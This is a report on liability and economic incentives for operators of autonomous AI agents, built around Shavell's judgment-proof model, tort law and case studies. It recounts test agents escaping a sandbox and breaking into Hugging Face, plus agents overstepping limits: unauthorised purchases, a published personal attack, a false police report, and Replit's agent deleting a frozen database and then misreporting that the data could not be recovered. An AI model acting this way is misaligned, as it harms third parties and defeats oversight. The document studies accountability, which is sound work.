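# Accountability and economic consequence for autonomous AI agents

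## Why an operator that does not pay for harm takes too much risk

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's database, with little or no human approval of each step. People use agents to write programs, answer customers, place orders and negotiate by email. An agent can also spend money that nobody told it to spend, delete records, or break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so either some person or company pays for the damage it causes or the victim bears the loss.

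The developer is the company that trains the underlying AI model. The operator is the person or company that deploys an AI agent and sets its task and permissions. The operator may also be the developer. A third party is someone the agent harms who had no contract with either.

An operator is accountable if it has to explain what its agent did and answer for it, and liable if it has to pay for the harm. It can meet either obligation without the other, for example by publishing a frank account of an incident and paying nobody. Liability still relies on accountability because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a liability rule can work only where some record connects the harm to whoever caused it. Victims rarely have such a record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined, but those people seldom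 got notice of the action, an identifier for it or a way to challenge it.

### The argument

The case for making operators pay comes from the economics of accidents, and nothing in it is peculiar to AI.

1. Care costs money. Testing, narrower permissions and human review all take staff time or slow the work down.
2. Whoever decides how much care to take compares its cost with the losses that they would bear themselves.
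3. Some of the losses from an accident fall on other people.
4. Those losses drop out of the comparison.
5. The decision-maker therefore skips some precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, and goes ahead with some activities that do more harm than good.

Few people dispute that taking care costs money. How much of the loss falls on others depends on the law and on how much the decision-maker owns. Critics focus most on the premise that decision-makers take care only to avoid losses they would bear themselves, since people also take care out of pride, habit or fear of bad publicity.

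Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity an externality. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes two incidents, drawn from press and first-hand reports, that differ in who bore the cost. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Because Heyneman bore the loss himself, he has good reason to set tighter limits next time. In February 2026, a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected. The damage fell on the maintainer, although it was the operator who had reportedly given the agent a free hand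 and had not read the post before publication.

Both incidents are also examples of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal is the party for whom someone else carries out a task. This report calls the party that carries it out the delegate, because it uses "agent" for the software. The problem arises when the delegate's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see what the delegate does, which economists call hidden action. Both conditions are necessary, because a delegate with the same aims needs no watching and a principal who can see every step can intervene. An operator is the principal of its AI agent. In a looser sense, it is also the delegate of the public, which wants it to be careful but cannot see whether it is. The public's problem is called moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss and cannot see how much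 care is taken.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs outside any contract, is the usual way to make whoever caused a loss pay for it. Under negligence, the party that caused the harm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's.

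In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement on how these rules apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, expect contracts to settle most disputes between companies that build and use AI, and negligence to govern most of what contracts leave out. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. Strict liability plays a small part, because the British statute on defective products generally covers AI only inside a physical product such as a car. According to Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, American courts have also mostly kept standalone software out of product liability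 by treating it as a service.

In English law, an operator is not vicariously liable for an AI agent, even one that works much as an employee would. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer may still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an AI. A few duties also cannot be delegated, so a hospital that owes its patients safe treatment is likely to be liable for a faulty AI tool even if it chose the tool with care. Outside such cases, a stranger harmed by an AI agent must usually show that a person or company was careless.

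### Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem

A court can order an operator to pay $10 million, but it cannot collect more than the operator has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it owes for the harm it caused, even if it has some money. Someone with $30,000 will treat the prospect of having to pay $100,000 exactly like the prospect of having to pay $30,000.

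Write *x* for the cost of care and *h* for the harm if an accident happens. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises, with each extra dollar of care achieving less than the one before. Society does best when the cost of care and the expected harm together are as small as possible, that is, when *x* minimises

*x + p(x) · h*

Now let *y* stand for the assets of the party that may cause the harm. Under strict liability it pays *h* or everything it has, whichever is less, so it minimises

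*x + p(x) · min(y, h)*

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the model in this form for parties that care only about their average gain or loss. If the party's assets *y* are at least as large as the harm *h*, the two expressions are the same and the party takes the right amount of care. If *y* is smaller, the party takes too little. The socially best level of spending on care is the point where the last dollar lowers expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −*p′(x)h* = 1. The party stops earlier, where −*p′(x)y* = 1, because it counts only the part of the harm it can pay for, and that part shrinks as its assets do.

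An operator that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also takes on too many risky activities. If it spends *x* on precautions, has assets of *y*, and causes harm *h* with probability *p(x)*, it goes ahead whenever its gain exceeds *x + p(x)y*, although the true cost is *x + p(x)h*. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

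An AI agent can put a small company in the same position. Suppose an operator has $2 million in assets and its AI agent could cause outsiders a $10 million loss. The chance of that loss is 2% a year, but the operator can cut it to 0.5% by spending $100,000 a year on a safety check, such as having a reviewer approve the agent's riskier actions.

| | Without the check | With the check | Saving from the check |
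|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss in a year | 2% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected payment by the operator | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The check costs $100,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm, so society is better off with it. The operator would save $30,000, so it skips the check. That takes neither malice nor stupidity. For the check to pay for itself, the operator would need enough money at risk that 1.5% of it came to $100,000, which is about $6.7 million, more than three times what it owns. (Strictly, spending on the check would also shrink the sum available to pay victims, but here that changes the operator's expected payment by only $500 a year.)

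The same operator will run agents that should not be run at all. If the agent brings in $60,000 a year after other costs and does $200,000 of expected harm, the operator still comes out $20,000 ahead on average.

A negligence rule reduces the problem somewhat, as Shavell showed in 1986, because a party that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If a court would regard the check as reasonable care, buying it would spare the operator its entire expected payment. The check would then be worth buying once the operator had $5 million at risk, instead of $6.7 million. An operator with $2 million would skip it under either rule. But under negligence, a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to ask whether the agent is worth running.

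The $2 million is partly the operator's choice. Shavell notes that firms can sometimes shield their assets from liability, and an operator could place its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that owns little. Courts and legislatures can respond by making the parent company liable for harm the subsidiary causes, which leads to better care if the parent can see what the subsidiary does. They can also require the operator to put up a bond in advance, which it loses if harm occurs. Insurance would also provide more money to pay for harm, but an operator with few assets has little reason to buy it, since most of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise never have paid.

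### What is different about AI agents

A human employee who does harm can lose a job, savings or liberty. Shavell lists the threat of prison as one way to deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. An AI agent has no savings and no court can jail it, so present law can deter harm only through the people and companies behind the agent.

AI agents also work fast, so they can repeat a mistake many times before somebody notices. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a clerk who misreads a page places one wrong order, while an agent places forty.

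Many copies of one agent can run at the same time, and copies of the same model share the same faults. Suppose the operator with $2 million runs ten copies, each able to cause a $10 million loss with the same yearly chances as before, and one $100,000 check covers all ten. If the copies failed independently, the operator would face about an 18% chance each year of losing everything without the check, and about 5% with it. The check would be worth about $268,000 to the operator, so it would buy it. If a shared flaw makes all ten fail together, the chance of ruin is back to 2% without the check and 0.5% with it. The check is again worth only $30,000 to the operator, which would not buy it, because the operator can lose at most $2 million however many copies fail. In both cases the check prevents $1.5 million of expected harm a year.

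Several parties also share responsibility for an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may build an application on it, and an operator or individual user sets the task. Lavy and colleagues think it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model owes a duty of care for uses it could not foresee. Liability may then fall on application developers and the businesses that deploy AI. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass that liability back to the model's developer. They may well also have less money than the developer.

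It is unsettled how far greater autonomy changes this. Pinsent Masons reads the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman highlights a concession that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable at high levels of autonomy unless tort law develops further. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by showing that the system acted autonomously. As Yao observes, the law does not settle how to divide liability between user and developer.

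*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised, the platform on which the agent acts for carelessness about basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. This is a sensible starting point, but Shavell's model adds the condition that the party in control must also have enough to lose. With AI agents, one company can easily have the control while another has the money.

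Sometimes the victim cannot find anyone to hold responsible. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone. That company can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when thousands of agents with different owners influence each other, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one person's choices. Lavy and colleagues left open how contracts between companies that run several AI agents affect their liability to outsiders, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says this question needs further work and perhaps legislation. An agent may not even have an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still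 running years after its owner's death.

### From harm to budget, and from budget to behaviour

Liability can make AI agents safer only if the harm they cause costs the company money and the company's finances influence how the agents behave. Either condition can be met without the other.

In Shavell's formula, harm reduces the operator's budget by min(*y*, *h*), the smaller of the operator's assets *y* and the harm *h*. The operator pays less than the full harm when it has too little money, when the victim cannot identify it, or when the law gives the victim no claim.

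*p(x)* links the operator's budget to the agent's behaviour by describing how much spending on care reduces the chance of an accident. In the example, the check cuts the chance of a loss from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the best check available for $100,000 cut it only to 1.9%. With $10 million at risk, that check would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, and the operator would be right to turn it down. Making the operator pay for all the harm would then leave the agent as dangerous as before.

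Liability could persuade an operator not to run an agent even when taking care would not reduce the risk. Shavell gives an example in which care makes no difference. An activity has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of the people who might do it would gain 5, and the rest would gain 15. If everyone has to pay for the full harm, only those who gain 15 go ahead, which is the right result because their gain exceeds the expected harm.

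Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that making operators pay for harm will change how their agents behave in many important cases. They compare it to a law that could punish only Wal-Mart when an employee committed murder. Wal-Mart can screen and supervise its staff, but it cannot foresee every crime an employee commits for private reasons, whereas the employee can choose not to commit it. They argue that people who run AI agents are often in Wal-Mart's position, because these people do not know the agent's real aims, cannot predict its choices, and cannot watch every step without losing the benefit of delegating. Arbel and his co-authors would therefore give AI agents a form of legal personality, so that the law could penalise them directly.

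Their argument depends on agents having fairly stable aims that differ from their operators' aims. Many of the failures on record look more ordinary, and some were fixed quickly. In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a charger, and Amazon soon released an update to block such answers. Other failures have been harder to prevent. Haykel recounts how an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post journalist's money on eggs in February 2025 without his permission. OpenAI had already built safeguards meant to stop that kind of purchase, but they failed.

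### Reputation, professional norms and regulation

The most serious objection to this argument is that companies take care for reasons besides legal liability. They want to keep their customers, their engineers have professional standards, and regulators tell them what to do. If these pressures are strong enough, an operator may buy the safety check even though its expected legal payments alone would not justify it.

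Losing its reputation can cost a company a lot of money. In April 2025, a customer-service chatbot at Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, invented a rule of one device per subscription, and many subscribers cancelled. The chief executive apologised publicly and gave refunds. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had penalised, and found that the loss of reputation cost the firms nearly nine times as much as the fines.

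That loss appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. In a 2011 version of the work, Armour and colleagues reported that news of a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. This is because customers who fear being harmed can leave or demand a lower price, while third parties have no business to withdraw.

Studies of pollution find similar results. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting companies lost about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty. They also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

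These studies cover banks and polluters. AI companies may differ in that they could lose business by harming outsiders. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system may worry the operator's customers, who have let the same software into their own systems. But the risk of losing customers restrains an operator only if those customers hear about the incident and know whose agent it was, and it does little to restrain an operator that has no customers, such as a hobbyist.

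Professional norms have the most effect in organised professions. English courts judge a professional by what a reasonable body of that profession would have done. They are likely to look to guidance from professional bodies, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has issued some on the use of AI. An accountant or surveyor who ignores such guidance risks their career. But anyone can set up an AI agent, and whoever deployed the coding agent in the software maintainer's case needed no licence. Norms also take time to form, and in a trade where nobody checks their agents, failing to check may look like normal practice.

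Unlike liability, regulation can work on operators with no money. A rule that requires the safety check applies equally to a company with $2 million and one with $2 billion. But the regulator has to know which check to require, and inspectors have to be able to tell whether the operator carries it out. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models, but that falls well short of checking what each operator lets an agent do. Shavell adds that a safety rule does not make anyone pay for the accidents that still happen. Even if a rule made the operator in the example run the check, the operator would still cause $50,000 of expected harm a year and expect to pay for only $10,000 of it, so it would keep running agents that earn too little to cover the rest.

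## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents, so it was both developer and operator. Hugging Face had no part in the test, although OpenAI was one of its customers. OpenAI could afford to pay for damage on this scale, so inability to pay would not explain any losses Hugging Face had to bear itself.

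### From the first warnings to the public admission

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents had to find and exploit security flaws, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The company had switched off the filters that keep its public models from hacking, to see the two models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to keep the agents away from the internet.

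There had been signs for weeks that the sandbox was not containing the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites missed warnings of this kind and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the state Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

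By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Several guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went looking for them. From 9 July they used a stranger's account at another company to store material for the attack. On 10 July an agent found leaked login details for Hugging Face accounts, and the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. On 13 July they altered code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but the change never reached a product.

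About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court filing summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They carried out some 17,600 actions. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and that its other public models, datasets and applications were unaffected. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that reviewed the agents' behaviour, found that some agents had altered records.

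Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's staff looked through the files the agents had left behind only after a separate alarm on 19 July, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. Bonta's account differs slightly in saying that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

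Press reports sometimes conflate these dates. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) could be read as saying that the hack took place on 21 July, which was eight days after the agents' last known activity inside Hugging Face.

### Who bore which cost

Hugging Face had to investigate the attack, replace stolen credentials and repair its systems. OpenAI also had a lot of repair work to do and may still have to pay penalties.

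| Cost | Who bears it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the break-in, replacing credentials, repairing servers | Hugging Face | No compensation reported |
| Loss of privacy | Owners of the five datasets | No compensation reported |
| Misuse of accounts and software at other companies | Those companies and their customers | Limited, by OpenAI's account |
| Investigation, outside experts and rebuilding at OpenAI | OpenAI | Largely incurred |
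| Shutting down the research model and models derived from it | OpenAI | Incurred in July |
| Defending lawsuits | OpenAI | Continuing |
| Penalties and surrendered profits | OpenAI, if California wins | Undecided |
| Damage to reputation | OpenAI | Hard to measure |
| Stronger defences against attacks like this one | Anyone with a computer on the internet | Hard to measure |

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) presents the request as his alternative to going to court. No payment seems to have been reported since. The $100 million was an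 opening request and Delangue had reasons to aim high, so it is not a reliable estimate of the damage.

The incident was also expensive for OpenAI. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike and outside lawyers, rebuilt the compromised parts of its research systems, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. OpenAI lost research but no sales from the shutdown, because it had never meant to sell that model.

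The commercial damage is harder to see. By 1 October OpenAI was rolling out Dots, a new system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, according to a photo caption in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). So the break-in did not keep the company out of the market for agents, although we can't tell from the launch how many customers reconsidered. OpenAI was also able to tell its customers that their data was safe, which probably limited the damage to its reputation, given what Armour and colleagues found about harm to third parties.

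Not every lawsuit against OpenAI can be counted as a consequence of the break-in. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October, but Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of their accusations resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Florida sued in June, before the break-in, although in September it asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

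### Was this an externality?

Hugging Face's loss fits the textbook definition of an externality, because OpenAI decided how to run the test and how closely to monitor it, while Hugging Face bore part of the harm. One could object that OpenAI also suffered heavily, so it already had good reason to be careful.

That reply is partly right. Shavell's model can be extended to show how far it goes. Keep *x*, *p(x)* and *h* as before, and add *L* for the operator's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding its systems. An operator that pays outsiders nothing minimises

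*x + p(x) · L*

while society does best when someone minimises

*x + p(x) · (L + h)*

The operator's own losses make it more careful, but not careful enough, because the total damage also includes *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in costs OpenAI $80 million and outsiders $20 million. A precaution that lowers the chance of a break-in by one percentage point is worth $800,000 to OpenAI and $1 million to society. OpenAI would buy it for $700,000 but turn it down at $900,000, and that refusal would be a fairly small mistake. If the agents had instead got into a hospital network and done $500 million of damage, with OpenAI's own losses unchanged, the precaution would be worth $5.8 million to society and still only $800,000 to OpenAI.

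Unlike rebuilding costs, a fine moves money from one party to another without using up anything of value, so it does not add to the damage society wants to avoid. A fine of *h* would give OpenAI the same reason to take care as paying *h* to Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would still bear its losses.

OpenAI's losses also depended on publicity. According to Bonta, the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. A company doesn't lose customers or face lawsuits over an incident that nobody outside hears about. The gap between the two numbers is a reason not to judge a company's incentives by its most famous accident, but it is only a rough guide to how much harm goes uncompensated, because some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

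A better argument against treating the break-in as purely a problem of incentives is that the same agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had a selfish reason to find out what they were doing, and it restarted the tests anyway. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It seems more likely that OpenAI misjudged *p(x)* than that it weighed the risk to strangers and accepted it.

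Even so, how hard a company works to understand its alarms depends partly on what it stands to lose. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had good reason to turn off filters that would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. A monitor that only alerted a human when an agent targeted a real company would have interfered with the measurement much less. OpenAI would have had more reason to build such a monitor if it had expected to pay for third parties' losses. The break-in was therefore partly an externality, and poor judgment made it worse.

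### The suit by LASST

Hugging Face knew who was responsible for the break-in and chose not to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, who told WIRED that Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" and that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face may well prefer a deal to a court case.

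LASST could not claim for Hugging Face's losses. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and argued that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they broke the state's computer crime statute. A private plaintiff under that law must show an injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. That injury is only weakly connected to a hack of another organization's servers, and OpenAI will probably challenge it.

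The suit also includes the economic argument as a legal claim. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST called OpenAI's habit of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice in itself. In support, LASST cited a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST argued that OpenAI was asking the public to pay for protection against risks it had helped to create.

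LASST is asking for a court order and its legal fees, but not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

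### Why hacking laws fit badly

California's computer crime statute applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" enters a computer system or causes another to enter it. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly targets intentional access. When a human hacker breaks in, the same person enters the system and knows they lack permission.

LASST, citing METR's report, says that some agents in the Hugging Face break-in described their own conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Nobody can sue an agent, though LASST can sue OpenAI. OpenAI says that no one there connected its agents with Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion had ended. If an employee had done the hacking, a court could often treat the employee's knowledge as the company's, but no settled rule does the same for what a software agent knew.

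LASST tries to close the gap by alleging both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding proof of something one already suspects. The warnings of May, June and early July support the second allegation, as does OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. But staff did investigate the alarms, and they repaired what they found before restarting. Their conduct could easily have been careless, which would not be enough to show knowledge.

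A rule that depends on knowledge also discourages monitoring, because the more closely a company monitors its agents, the more it knows and the easier it is to sue. A company that keeps no records and reads no alerts has a better defence, unless a court finds that it deliberately avoided finding out. LASST's proposed order has the same weakness, because it would forbid OpenAI only from *knowingly* causing unauthorised access. If another group of agents escaped without anybody noticing, OpenAI could argue that it had not breached that part of the order.

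### What section 1714.46 changes

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code.

The section prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents' independent choices broke the causal chain between its own conduct and the damage. OpenAI could otherwise have made that argument, since it never told the agents to attack Hugging Face and describes what they did as unintended.

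But the plaintiff must still prove everything the underlying law requires, even when a defence is unavailable. The hacking statute requires knowledge, and section 1714.46 does not attribute what an agent "knew" to its developer. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that a reasonably careful laboratory would have stopped or contained the tests, and that OpenAI's failure to do so caused Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI could still argue that it had fixed the faults it knew about and could not have foreseen the rest. The plaintiff's burden would be lighter if a court held such testing to be "ultrahazardous", because American law imposes strict liability for ultrahazardous activities.

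The section's wording is also a problem for LASST, because it concerns harm that the AI caused *to the plaintiff*, and the agents never touched LASST's computers. The staff hours LASST diverted may or may not count as such harm. Hugging Face would not have this problem, which is another reason its absence from the case matters.

### California's suit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His case is easier than LASST's in some respects. He is suing on behalf of the people of California, so he does not need to show that his own office was injured, and his theory does not depend entirely on what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face in the second week of July.

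Part of Bonta's case is about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and Bonta says it did not follow its own policies. The important evidence for this claim is what OpenAI promised and what it did in its own laboratory. The other part is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community and is usually associated with things like pollution or blocked roads. Bonta argues that testing hazardous models without proper safeguards endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that these people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves". The state will presumably have to persuade a court that a general risk to computer networks is similar enough to harms like pollution to count as a public nuisance.

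Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and surrender its profits from the alleged violations. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of those penalties depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting each of the 700 agents would give $3.5 million, and counting each of the 17,600 actions would give $88 million. A court could also count misleading statements, or the people who read them. None of these methods measures the harm to Hugging Face, so the penalty could be far too low or far too high to give OpenAI the right incentive.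 Profits are no easier to assess, since the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not sell.

The court order may therefore matter more than the money. Like a regulator, a judge would decide which precautions OpenAI must take, and would have difficulty knowing which ones are effective. Bonta complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. If he is right, the court will first need to find out what happened in the other incidents.

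According to Boone, Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. His point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about who gets sued but a weaker defence, because an industry's normal practice is a poor guide to reasonable care if the whole industry tests its models unsafely. No ruling had been reported in this case or LASST's by early December.

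Even if both suits succeed completely, neither is likely to pay for Hugging Face's repairs. LASST has asked for no damages. In California's case, the penalties would go to public funds, and restitution would be based on what OpenAI wrongly gained rather than what Hugging Face lost.

### Other laboratories and the federal response

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by a coalition of advocacy groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI), lists two involving Anthropic. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The other involved getting past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November. They too want an injunction,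 and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes their aim as halting further development. Such an order would go well beyond making companies pay for harm, because it would stop useful activity as well as harmful activity.

The US Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. That remit is better suited to protecting a company's customers than a third party like Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed one liability bill, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another, the CLAIM Act. The Trump administration has also expressed support for liability.

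California's section 1714.46 doesn't address whether a developer is liable for a break-in that it neither ordered nor knew about, or whether the victim has to prove carelessness. A federal law would help a victim in Hugging Face's position most if it settled both questions. It would help less if the victim still had to bring the case itself, against a company whose business it wanted to keep.

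## Air Canada's chatbot and Replit's coding agent

Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests, but customers have usually accepted terms that determine who pays when a product goes wrong. An Air Canada passenger and a software entrepreneur using Replit each lost out by relying on the company's AI. The passenger recovered money through a tribunal, while the entrepreneur received a promise from Replit's chief executive.

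### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

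In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers decided the case mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, among which it counted the chatbot. It gave no reason. Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. (In California, section 1714.46 now rules out a similar defence.)

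Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked or what care it had taken, so the wrong answer was nearly enough on its own to show carelessness, which in practice comes close to strict liability.

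The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in all with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88, so two slips in addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but never produced the text, so Rivers had no clause to apply. A company that produced a clause supporting its case might have done better. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. It took Moffatt 15 months to get a ruling, and the airline would have paid nothing to a passenger who received the same answer and gave up.

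### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live company database, even though he had put the project under a freeze that prohibited changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

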